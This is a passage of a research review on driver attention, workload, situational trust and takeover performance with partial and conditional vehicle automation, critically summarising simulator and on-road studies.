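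The easier kind of driving left less attention for the sounds, though it should have left more if capacity were fixed. Shrinking capacity would explain this. Tiredness and drowsiness are unlikely explanations in the simulator, where the drives lasted only about five minutes. But the drivers' minds may have started to wander quickly, or supervising the car may have taken more attention than they realised. To find out, researchers would also need to record which hazards the drivers noticed. Drivers absorbed in supervising should notice more of them than drivers whose capacity has shrunk or whose minds are wandering.

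### Do people's minds wander because they trust the automation?

Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an airport approach in a simulator and reported what they were thinking about. When the automation did more and the pilots didn't need to interact with it, they were more likely to think about unrelated things instead of planning the rest of the flight.

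They might have done so because they trusted the automation or because they had nothing to do. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested the first explanation. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around 67 groups of obstacles. The autopilot turned the wrong way 27 times on one day and 5 times on another. When an orange circle warned of a collision, the volunteer had to order an emergency descent. About every two minutes, a second screen asked whether the volunteer's attention had been on the task, on something related to it (such as their own performance) or on something unrelated.

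The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for the less reliable one. But the researchers found no evidence that they had more unrelated thoughts while supervising it (p = 0.518). Unrelated thoughts did increase over time, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten (p = 0.006). In those last ten minutes, another third of reports described thoughts related to the task, so people were fully focused on it only about a fifth of the time.

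This is evidence against the idea that people's minds wander because they have come to trust the automation, but sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about demand, because both days were dull. On a five-point scale, the volunteers rated the mental demand at 1.88 with the unreliable autopilot and 1.66 with the reliable one.

Participants caught most of the autopilot's errors even though their minds wandered. The paper appears to swap the results for the two days, since it reports that people caught an average of 23.4 errors on the day when the autopilot made only five. With the figures switched back, they caught 87% of the unreliable autopilot's errors and 92% of the reliable one's. But the orange circle made the errors easy to spot, and a supervisor who has to notice a problem without a warning might do much worse.

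### Is supervising a car less work than driving it?

In 2014, de Winter and co-authors reviewed research on how automation affects drivers' workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next). According to Vasta and Biondi, the review found that workload was higher in manual than in automated driving. But it relied on drivers' own ratings, mostly from simulators, and paid little attention to partial automation.

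Vasta and Biondi's review fills that gap by combining 41 papers, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with partial automation. Each result is a standardised mean change, the difference between the two modes relative to how much the scores vary. A change of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher with automation.

| Measure | Change with automation | 95% confidence interval |
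|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' own ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, physiological signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, behavioural tests | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road and other areas relevant to driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing secondary tasks | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

Vasta and Biondi conclude that workload is probably about the same with and without automation. But the average difference is close to zero partly because drivers tended to rate automation as slightly easier, while the behavioural tests suggested that it was slightly harder.

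Stapel and co-authors (2019) found this disagreement within a single experiment. Sixteen people drove on real roads for about three hours, partly by hand and partly with automation. They rated how hard the driving felt on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The researchers measured cognitive load with a detection response task, in which the driver responds to a simple signal every few seconds. Slower responses usually mean that the driver has less attention to spare.

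The drivers rated automated driving as less work but responded more slowly during it. Drivers who were used to automation said it was easier, while those who were new to it reported no difference. Heart rate didn't differ between the two modes.

Stapel and co-authors concluded that monitoring the automation increased cognitive load even though it felt easier. If so, experienced drivers may underestimate how much attention supervision takes. But a driver whose mind has drifted would also respond slowly. In a 2018 study, Biondi and co-authors interpreted a similar decline in performance during automated driving as a sign of lower workload. Slow responses alone therefore can't show whether a driver is working harder or has stopped paying attention. Drivers' ratings of their own effort can't show this either, because Stapel and co-authors argue that drivers may misjudge it.

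There is also little evidence that people respond more slowly with automation. Only two of the eight studies with behavioural tests in Vasta and Biondi's review found a significant overall difference, and one of those was by Stapel and co-authors.

The length of the drive may explain some of the conflicting results. Biondi and co-authors (2023) tested 71 drivers on real roads in sessions of about 160 minutes. Response times were no different overall, but they lengthened faster with automation. Zhang and co-authors (2021) ran an hour-long simulator experiment with 48 people, and those with automation responded more slowly after 40 minutes. They also showed stronger alpha waves, a brain rhythm that researchers have linked to fatigue, mind wandering and greater workload, so this finding doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations.

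McDonnell and co-authors (2023) found the opposite trend among 30 drivers who were new to automation. The drivers responded more slowly overall with automation but got faster as the drive went on. They may have been learning how to supervise the car, which would have hidden any decline in vigilance.

### Do drivers look away because they are bored?

Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising an automated car bores drivers, who then look around or do something else to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. This would explain why drivers look away more with automation even though their workload is about the same.

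If the boredom explanation is right, automated driving should feel like less work when drivers have no secondary task to fill the time. But in the 12 studies without secondary tasks, drivers rated the workload of the two modes almost equally, with a difference of 0.06 (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.38). This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because drivers could still look out of the side window or daydream, and the interval is also consistent with a modest difference.

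In five studies, drivers did a secondary task during both manual and automated driving, and they rated manual driving as considerably more work (a difference of 0.58). Automation seems to make it easier to do something else while driving, so drivers may take up other tasks because they can, whether or not they are bored.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) examines where drivers look when they have no secondary task. Thirty-four people sat in a real car body facing a wide curved screen and drove a simulated route with country roads, a motorway, roadworks and traffic jams. The simulated car had conditional automation and repeatedly asked them to take over. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could sense its surroundings.

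Drivers spent about 60% more of their time looking at the tablet with automation than in manual driving, and a third as much looking at the speedometer. The time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between the two modes (p = 0.506), so the comparison doesn't support Cai and colleagues' conclusion that drivers focus more on the road environment when driving manually.

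The extra time on the tablet isn't necessarily a sign of inattention either, since the tablet showed what the automation was doing. Vasta and Biondi had a similar problem because they counted looks at the instrument panel as looks away from driving. When they analysed the areas separately, drivers with automation still looked less at the road and more at places other than the road and instrument panel.

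Drivers who do have secondary tasks seem to behave differently. Cai and colleagues cite a study on public roads by Pipkorn and co-authors (2024), in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze to the road when driving manually and 41% during automated driving. Having something else to look at may explain much of the gap between the two studies, but the cars, roads and instructions also differed.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show the effects of prolonged monitoring, because each automated stretch lasted only a few minutes. In Miller and Boyle's (2019) 40-minute drives, drivers with partial automation took longer glances away from the road in the last part of the drive than in the first, while manual drivers didn't. This could reflect boredom, or drivers gradually learning that the car needs less watching.

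Experience with a system might have the same effect over months. Naujoks and co-authors (2016) and Solís-Marcos and co-authors (2018) found that partial automation led to more secondary tasks only among drivers who were used to it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that experienced drivers have a lower workload and look for something else to do, and that they may also trust the system too much. These explanations call for different remedies, since a more engaging task might help a bored driver but wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about what the car can do.

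### Can a second task keep a driver alert?

A second task could keep a driver awake and stop her mind from wandering. It could also take her eyes off the road, which matters most with partial automation. A rough way to compare the benefit with the cost is:

chance of noticing a hazard = share of time looking at the road × chance of noticing it while looking

In this invented example, a driver with no second task initially notices 95% of the hazards she looks at, but only 70% after an hour. Reading prevents this decline completely but takes her eyes off the road. A spoken quiz takes a little of her attention but lets her keep watching the road.

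| Situation | Time looking at the road | Chance of noticing while looking | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive, no second task | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| After an hour, no second task | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| After an hour, reading | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| After an hour, spoken quiz | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Reading makes her less likely to notice a hazard even though it keeps her fully alert. It would help only if, without it, her chance of noticing a hazard while looking fell below about 63%. The quiz helps after an hour but would have slightly hindered her at the start. The calculation assumes she either sees a hazard at once or misses it, so it overstates the harm of glancing away briefly from hazards that stay visible for a while.

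Extra tasks can make people much worse at catching automation failures. In the 1993 flight simulation, some people with two manual tasks missed most of the failures. However, the sessions were short and failures were frequent, so there was little boredom for the extra tasks to relieve.

Drivers can give some of the attention that automation frees to the traffic around them, even when they have a secondary task. In a study by He and co-authors (2022), 32 people had a secondary task during a 20-minute simulator drive. Those with partial automation looked at the task for longer than manual drivers did, but they also spent longer looking at cues to what the traffic would do next.

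Most of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed can't show whether a second task keeps drivers alert, because they compare automated driving with manual driving. A direct test would give drivers no second task, a listening task or a reading task on long automated drives, and record where they look and which hazards they notice. If a listening task counters boredom, drivers who have one should do no better than the others at first, but better as the drive goes on.

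With conditional automation, reading does little harm while the car is in control, and it might keep the driver awake. But it makes taking over harder, particularly if she is holding a phone or a tablet.

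## Which traffic and road situations change trust in an automated vehicle?

Drivers report less trust in an automated car after another vehicle cuts in close ahead, and riders report less trust when the car overtakes without a clear view. The amount of traffic has a weaker effect, at least on real roads. Trust ratings also depend on what people can see from their seat, and a scene that looks easy to them may be hard for the car.

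General questions about automation can miss changes in trust between driving situations. Holthausen, Walker and colleagues (2020) therefore designed a questionnaire about trust in a particular driving situation, presented in *Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD)*. It builds on Hoff and Bashir's argument that different influences affect different kinds of trust. Holthausen's thesis, *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, describes a first validation study that supported treating situational trust as a separate kind. But many researchers still use their own questions, with scales of five to ten points, which makes scores hard to compare across experiments.

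### Heavy traffic

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, compared light and heavy traffic in a simulator with conditional automation. They analysed data from 50 of their 72 volunteers. Each person did four drives of about five minutes, and in every drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Drivers saw an on-screen message to brake in two drives and had to notice the problem unaided in the other two.

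After each drive, people rated how well they understood the system, how far they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. These are the averages of the three answers, on a seven-point scale:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Heavy traffic lowered trust by 0.61 points when the car gave a warning and made no difference when it didn't. This doesn't fit Correa-Jullian and colleagues' suggestion that a warning partly compensates for the effect of traffic, since traffic had an effect only when there was a warning. Perhaps tailgating without a warning lowers trust so much that traffic has little further effect. The paper reports only ratings, so it can't show whether people in heavy traffic watched the road more closely or braked sooner.

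The effect of traffic was even smaller on real roads. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla along an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam, sometimes by hand and sometimes with partial automation. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked them to rate their trust in the situation from 1 to 10. When the automation was on, they also rated their trust in it.

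Trust in the situation averaged 84.9% of the scale on a quiet highway and 82.1% on a busy one with more lanes and several interchanges. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but amounted to about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Trust in the automation did not differ significantly between types of road.

Asking drivers about their trust in both the situation and the automation was useful, because a driver can feel less safe in traffic without trusting the car less. With the automation on, drivers reported more trust in the situation (83.7%) than in the automation (75.4%). Stapel and colleagues think this is because drivers were confident they could handle problems themselves.

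Drivers kept their feet closer to the pedals on the quiet highway than on the busy one, the opposite of what we would expect if busy traffic made them readier to intervene. But all except one of them drove the quiet highway first, so they may simply have settled into a more comfortable position later. They switched off the adaptive cruise control about equally often on the two highways, and steered against the lane centring about three times a minute on every type of road.

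After the drive, people said they were comfortable using the automation on congested highways but less comfortable in unstable traffic. A slow queue contains many cars, but they mostly do what the driver expects. The predictability of traffic may therefore matter more than its density.

### Merging and braking vehicles

In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) studied sudden changes in traffic more directly. In their simulator, 25 people supervised partial automation on a motorway at 100 km/h. A car merged from a slip road 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead. The traffic in front then braked at 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared, the last of which is close to an emergency stop. After each event, people rated how dangerous it was and how much they trusted the automation.

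He and colleagues fitted a model to each set of ratings. Leaving out the terms for personal characteristics and repeated events, and taking their logarithm as the natural one, the models are:

perceived risk = constant − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap) + 0.20 × braking

trust = constant − 6.27 ÷ (shortest time to collision) − 0.13 × braking

The gap is in metres and braking is in metres per second squared. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the cars would hit each other if neither changed speed.

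In the first model, halving the gap adds about 1.7 points to perceived risk, whether the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 10 or from 10 to 5. Trust falls by about 0.6 points when the time to collision drops from 10 seconds to 5, but by 1.6 points when it drops from 4 seconds to 2, so trust changes little until a collision is fairly close. Of the 25 people, 12 rated their trust at 7 or more after every event except the most severe.

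When He and colleagues averaged the ratings across people, trust was strongly correlated with risk, with lower trust in riskier events (r = −0.92). The correlation within individuals was weaker (r = −0.65) and statistically significant for only 13 of them. People also rated risk and trust one after the other, which may have strengthened the correlation.

The lower trust may have been partly justified. The automation responded to a merging car only once the car's centre had crossed the lane marking, which He and colleagues considered typical of current systems. A driver who had seen the car coming for several seconds had reason to trust the automation less for reacting so late.

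Seven people braked in at least one event. Harder braking correlated more strongly with lower trust (r = −0.45) than with higher perceived risk (r = 0.28). People gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have braked because they distrusted the car, or trusted it less because they'd had to brake.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and the car's driving style

An encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist puts someone outside the car at risk, and people seem to care how the car treats that person. For *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) took 18 people around a test track in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself. Someone in the back seat, whom the researchers introduced as a technician, was actually driving it with a second set of controls.

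This hidden driver used a defensive style, with gentle acceleration, early braking and plenty of distance from other road users, and an aggressive style, with harder acceleration and braking, later movements and less distance. Participants experienced both and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven situations.

| Situation | Median trust, defensive | Median trust, aggressive | p-value for driving style |
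|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | 6 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Overtaking a moving car | 5 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Roundabout | 6 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Stopping at a closing barrier | 6.5 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Passing a cyclist | 6 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Meeting an oncoming car | 6 | 6 | 0.82 |

Driving style clearly affected trust when the car passed a cyclist. The defensive car pulled out earlier and left more room in case the cyclist wobbled, and participants took this as a sign that it recognised the risk.

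Opinions were more mixed at the pedestrian crossing. Some people trusted the aggressive car more there because it came to a complete stop, which they saw as considerate to the pedestrian. The defensive car avoided stopping completely where possible. A driving style that feels careful in one situation can seem less careful in another, and people may care most about being able to predict what the car will do.

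Overtaking did not feel safe with either the aggressive or the defensive driving style. The road ahead was partly hidden, and several participants objected to the car overtaking there at all. The aggressive car felt jerky, and the defensive one seemed too slow for the manoeuvre.

Ekman and colleagues argue that driving style matters more in some situations than in others. That is plausible, but they tested its effect separately in each situation. A significant result in three situations and not in the other four doesn't prove that the effects differ, especially with only 18 people. They also describe the barrier as an easy scene in which style mattered little, because nobody marked it when drawing how their trust had changed during the drive. But the ratings people gave for it during the drive differed significantly between styles.

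The experiment shows little about monitoring or intervention, because Ekman and colleagues asked people about their trust but did not measure where they looked or whether they tried to take over.

### Road type, weather and visibility

Ekman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Frison and co-authors in which people trusted automated vehicles more on highways and rural roads than in urban areas. Urban areas combine several features that could each lower trust, such as pedestrians, junctions and parked vehicles that block the view, so comparing a city with a highway can't show which of them is responsible.

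In the study by Stapel and colleagues, part of the route was a winding road with narrow lanes, an 80 km/h limit and several roundabouts. Drivers' trust in the situation did not differ significantly between this road and the quiet highway. They switched off the adaptive cruise control more often on the winding road, but mainly because they had to slow down for the roundabouts. The system wasn't designed for roundabouts, and the researchers had discouraged drivers from using it there, so switching it off was appropriate and is little evidence of how much they trusted the system.

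Bad weather is harder to interpret because it can impair both the driver's view and the car's sensors. *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments in snow or fog in which some drivers had a display showing how well the automation was working.

Two studies compared drivers with and without a display that shows when the car is having difficulty in poor visibility. In Helldin et al. (2013), drivers with the display trusted the automation less and looked at the road less, but took back control faster when they needed to. In Kunze et al. (2019), drivers with the display also trusted the automation less, but they paid more attention to the road and did less of their secondary task. These results suggest that drivers will trust automation less in poor visibility if a display shows that the car is having difficulty,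 but not how much the weather alone would lower their trust.

Failures unrelated to weather may also make people less willing to use automation in bad weather. In a simulator study by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 40% of participants agreed before the drives that they would hand over driving to the automation in conditions such as fog, glare or rain. Only about 10% agreed afterwards, although the study varied only traffic and warnings.

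### When a scene looks easier or harder than it is

Lower trust in a difficult scene is appropriate if the car is more likely to fail there. To examine this, Walker and colleagues compared 62 people's trust with the judgements of three engineers developing a small automated car for a university campus in Eindhoven.

The engineers saw nine urban scenes from above and rated how reliably the finished car would handle each one, from 1 to 5. The other participants approached the same scenes in a driving simulator. The simulation paused at the critical moment so they could rate how sure they were that the car could cope, and it never showed them the outcome.

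Trust differed significantly from the engineers' median rating in five scenes:

| Scene | Median trust | Engineers' median | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 | The bus hides oncoming traffic |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 | The car must detect the pedestrian |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | The car must turn round and find another route |
| Hill | 5 | 4 | Oncoming traffic may be out of sight |
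| Junction | 4 | 3 | The car must detect a crossing truck |

Both the hill and the bus could hide an oncoming vehicle, but people were wary of the bus and very confident on the hill. A bus is an obvious obstacle, whereas an empty road leading up to a crest may not look dangerous. Among participants' explanations of their ratings, 76% described the hill as safe, compared with 37% for the bus and 32% for the pedestrian crossing.

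This suggests that trust can depend more on how dangerous a scene looks than on what the car can handle. That is an inference, because Walker and colleagues did not ask people how dangerous each scene felt. It also doesn't explain the junction result, where many people apparently assumed that the sensors would detect the truck. They may have overestimated the technology rather than misjudged the danger.

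The engineers' ratings are also an uncertain standard. The car was not ready for road tests, so nobody knew how reliable it was. In the roundabout scene, the median rating was 4 and the standard deviation was 1.7, which is possible only if the three engineers gave ratings of 1, 4 and 5. The statistical test treated each median as an exact measure of reliability. The engineers also viewed the scenes from above, so they may have seen hazards that people in the simulator could not, although drivers on real roads face the same disadvantage.

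Stapel and colleagues found signs that drivers overlook less visible risks on real roads. Participants could press a sensor on their thumb whenever they felt at risk. They pressed it in only 3.2% of cases when they were less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Such a gap leaves almost no time to react if that vehicle brakes, but it may feel normal while both vehicles are moving at the same speed.

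The researchers contrast this with moments when the car was less than three seconds from a collision. They say drivers often found these moments risky, but participants pressed the sensor in only 5.3% of them. Half of the participants said they had sometimes forgotten to press it, so the low percentages don't prove that they felt safe the rest of the time.

### Trust after takeover requests and malfunctions

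A person's trust in an automated car in a given situation can depend on what the car did a few minutes earlier. Trust tends to rise while the car drives without problems and to fall after a takeover request or a malfunction. In simulator drives, trust has recovered after a short period of faultless driving. Stapel and colleagues cite research on recovery after system faults, in which trust grew as people learned more about the automation.

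A malfunction may damage trust mainly because it surprises people. Those who learn beforehand what can go wrong and how the car will respond may therefore lose little trust when a malfunction happens. Repeated takeover requests could do more harm than a single one because they make the first look less like an exception.

In the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, the car failed in all four drives, so trust had little chance to recover. Before the drives, 74% of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28% agreed afterwards. No comparison group drove without failures, so using the simulator itself could have caused some of the drop, though such a large drop is hard to explain without the failures.

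Dangerous traffic, such as a close merge, can lower trust at the time but raise it later if the car copes. In a study by He and colleagues, participants went through 20 merging and braking events in which the automation reacted slowly but never failed. Their average trust rose from 6.84 out of 10 before the drive to 7.92 after it. Their trust was also about 0.4 points higher after the second occurrence of an event than after the first.

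After the drive, people also rated monitoring as more necessary than they had before it (4.56 out of 10, up from 2.96). They apparently came to trust the car more while also recognising that they needed to watch it, so a rise in trust does not necessarily mean complacency.

### Do simulator results hold on real roads?

In the results so far, danger changed trust more in a simulator than on real roads, even though people in a simulator know that they can't be hurt. In He and colleagues' simulator study, cutting the time to collision from 4 seconds to 2 lowered trust by about 1.6 points. In Stapel and colleagues' study on real roads, trust differed by only about a quarter of a point between quiet and busy highways.

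But the simulated events were much more severe. He and colleagues had the traffic brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, while Stapel and colleagues counted anything above 2.5 as strong braking. People in the simulator also gave their ratings straight after each event, while those on the road gave theirs every 40 seconds, usually when nothing unusual had just happened.

Drivers on the road could also keep small problems from becoming serious by correcting the steering at any time, and they kept a foot on or above the pedals for about two-thirds of the time they used adaptive cruise control. In the simulator, people could brake or accelerate but not steer. If drivers feel safe partly because they can step in, being unable to steer could make the same traffic more frightening.

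Studies on real roads also disagree about whether driving an automated car changes people's overall trust in it. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured people's trust before they drove two such cars, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. They found major changes, which He and colleagues describe as an improvement. Stapel and colleagues found no significant change after about an hour of driving, even among people who had never used automation. They suggest the drive may have been too short, or that their introduction to the system had already given people realistic expectations.

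These comparisons can't isolate the effect of physical danger, because the events, controls and questions all differed. A better test would stage the same merge in a simulator and on a closed track, keeping the distance, automation and questions the same. The track would still be safer than a public road, but people would feel the braking and know that a collision was possible. Researchers could also record where people looked and when they reached for the brake, to see whether a drop in trust changes what drivers do.

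## How do traffic and available time affect taking back control?

Trust ratings measure how drivers feel about an automated car in traffic, not how well they can take over from it. In a simulator experiment with conditional automation, drivers started to steer or brake almost a second later when there were other vehicles around them, and they crashed more often. Drivers also respond more slowly when the car gives them more time, but those takeovers tend to be safer, so takeover time alone doesn't show how safe a takeover was.

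### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading when her car beeps because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. She has to notice the signal, look up, understand the scene, choose what to do, act, and then stabilise the car. Some of these steps overlap, since she can move her hands to the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

Researchers often stop measuring takeover time once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The measure therefore leaves out the last step of the takeover, when the driver may still lose control of the car.

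| Step | What traffic changes | What a short time budget changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | Probably little | Probably little |
| Look up and reach for the controls | Little | She may not settle into a good driving position |
| Understand the scene | She has more vehicles to find, some of them behind her | She may not check the mirrors |
| Choose what to do | Changing lanes may not be safe | She has less time to compare braking with steering |
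| Act | She may have to brake or steer harder | She starts sooner and may overreact |
| Stabilise the car | She has less room for error | She has less distance in which to do it |

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use "rush control" to mean a response the driver must make before she fully understands the scene.

### What a second costs at 120 km/h

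A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres every second, so a time budget of 7 seconds gives the driver about 233 metres. If she takes 2.5 seconds to respond and the car holds its speed until then, she has 150 metres left. If she takes 1.3 seconds longer, she has about 107 metres left.

The braking she needs to stop in time is her speed squared divided by twice the remaining distance:

| Takeover time | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
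|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 83 m | 150 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 seconds | 127 m | 107 m | 5.2 m/s² |

The delay uses up 43 metres, so she has to brake about 40% harder. She can still stop, since emergency braking slows a car at around 8 metres per second squared, but a driver close behind her might not. If she changes lanes instead, she has less time to find a gap.

### An experiment with three levels of traffic

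Gold and co-authors (2016) tested how traffic affects taking back control, using 72 people in a driving simulator in Munich. Half were young (average age 23) and half were older (average age 67). The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told participants that they didn't have to monitor the car, but it would sometimes prompt them to take over.

Each person did three takeovers, about six minutes apart. The car gave a double beep and switched its automation off just as a stopped vehicle appeared 233 metres ahead in the same lane, which left 7 seconds to respond. The neighbouring lanes were empty in one takeover. In the other two, they held 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, with gaps of 100 or 50 metres. The participant's car was always next to the middle of a gap, so changing lanes was possible.

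| | No traffic | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.57 s | 3.42 s | 3.51 s |
| Average shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.72 s | 1.59 s |

Both levels of traffic led to significantly more crashes, into either the stopped vehicle or cars in the neighbouring lanes, than the empty road (p = 0.003 and p = 0.002). Gold and co-authors put the risk of a crash in traffic at more than about 10%. People also swerved harder in the denser traffic, with an average peak sideways acceleration of 4.31 m/s², compared with 2.85 m/s² on the empty road.

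Traffic did not affect how soon people put their hands on the wheel. The delay came afterwards, presumably while they were looking around and deciding what to do. No measure differed significantly between 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre, so the presence of other vehicles may matter more than their number. But the experiment tested no densities between an empty road and 10 vehicles per kilometre, so it can't show at what density the effect begins.

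The late start probably explains most of the drop in time to collision. At a steady speed, time to collision falls by one second for every second the driver waits. In the denser traffic, drivers waited 0.94 seconds longer than on the empty road, and their shortest time to collision was 1.18 seconds lower. The crashes may have a further cause, because a driver who pulls out into a 50-metre gap can hit something even if she reacts at once.

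The experiment didn't include people who were driving by hand when the stopped vehicle appeared. Some manual drivers would probably have crashed too, so the crash figures don't show how much danger the automation added.

Half of the participants also played a guessing game throughout the drive, as a stand-in for a hands-free phone call. They asked yes-or-no questions to work out which animal the experimenter had in mind. The game clearly took up attention, since people who weren't playing moved their eyes over an area more than 50% wider. But it had no significant effect on takeover time. It may have slightly shortened the time to collision (p = 0.042), although the overall test of the game's effect across all the measures was not significant.

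One 79-year-old playing the game didn't respond to a takeover request, and the experimenter had to step in after 5 seconds. The experimenter had been answering a question when the beep sounded and may have drowned it out. Gold and co-authors left the participant out of the averages.

### Time budgets, phones and practice

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

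The most direct evidence comes from studies that compared two conditions. These are the average differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Traffic instead of no traffic | +0.49 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
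| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The traffic figure comes from at most five studies. The time-budget figure is an average across studies that compared different budgets, so it is not the effect of each extra second.

Handheld devices seem to slow drivers mainly because their hands are occupied. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the takeover request. This fits the much smaller effect of visual tasks that leave the hands free, and the guessing game's lack of effect on takeover time in Munich. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

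They also fitted a statistical model to all the studies at once, to separate influences that often occur together. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with conditional automation, an audible request, a visual task, empty hands and no other road users to consider. A handheld device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and other road users raise it to 2.58. The effects multiply in this model, so a driver who faces both would take about 3.25 seconds. If urgency is low and the driver has neither a handheld device nor other road users to consider, the model predicts 3.43 seconds.

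In the model, a handheld device adds only 0.56 seconds to the urgent takeover, less than half the 1.3-second difference in the direct comparisons. This is partly because the device multiplies the takeover time, which adds fewer seconds when that time is already short. The 1.3 seconds is therefore a rough average, and a driver in an emergency may lose less.

Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and people respond about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. They may have learned what to do, or they may trust the car less after a takeover request and watch it more closely. Either way, an owner whose car has driven without trouble for months will probably respond more slowly than the studies' averages suggest.

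The averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between people (r = 0.82), so a change that adds a second to the average could add more than that for the slowest drivers. Almost all the studies took place in simulators, where drivers may feel little need to hurry.

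### Does traffic make drivers slower or faster?

A later review of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis appears to contradict these results. They found that takeover time fell by 10.8% with each step up from free-flowing traffic, according to the NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. In the Munich experiment, by contrast, takeover time was 33% longer with 10 vehicles per kilometre than on an empty road.

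Both results can be right if the studies with heavy traffic also differed in other ways. In this invented example, each study finds that more traffic adds half a second:

| | No traffic | Moderate traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study with a long time budget | 3.5 s | 4.0 s | – |
| Study with a short time budget | – | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Average | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.5 s |

Across the studies, drivers took back control faster on average when there was traffic, though other differences between the studies may explain this. Sekadakis and Yannis used statistical methods to separate these effects, but such methods can't fully correct for differences that the studies don't report or that nearly always occur together.

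Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they compared different studies. Takeovers that required a more complex response had slightly shorter takeover times. Complexity is unlikely to be the cause, because the complex takeovers also tended to be more urgent, and urgency makes people respond sooner.

Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that drivers are more attentive in heavy traffic. This is plausible because a busy road gives people a reason to look up before a takeover request. The effect would be hard to detect in the Munich experiment, where the researchers arranged the surrounding vehicles just before each request. Traffic could therefore speed up the first steps of a takeover and slow the later ones, and the net effect would depend on whether the driver had been watching the road.

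The two sources also measure different aspects of traffic. Traffic volume describes how busy the whole road is, while Gold and co-authors varied the vehicles that a driver had to steer between. On a very full road, a driver may have no gap to move into. She can then only brake, and she can start braking without checking her mirrors.

Across the 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis also found that urgent takeover requests were associated with 36.7% longer takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The two teams may have defined urgency differently, or the studies with urgent requests may have been unusual in other ways.

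Comparisons within experiments are better evidence of how traffic affects a driver who has to take over, because the same people faced the same hazard with and without other vehicles. They suggest that traffic delays the first action when the driver has to work out where the other vehicles are. There is weaker evidence that busy roads keep drivers alert enough to outweigh this delay.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

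Drivers do not always respond as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to respond quickly and her motivation to do so, a distinction they take from research on ordinary braking. A driver with plenty of time may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she touches the controls, while a driver with little time skips these steps and so has a shorter takeover time, even though her situation is worse.

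In an earlier experiment by Gold and co-authors (2013), also at 120 km/h, people had a time budget of either 5 or 7 seconds. Their average takeover times show what the faster group gained and lost, again assuming that the car holds its speed until the driver acts:

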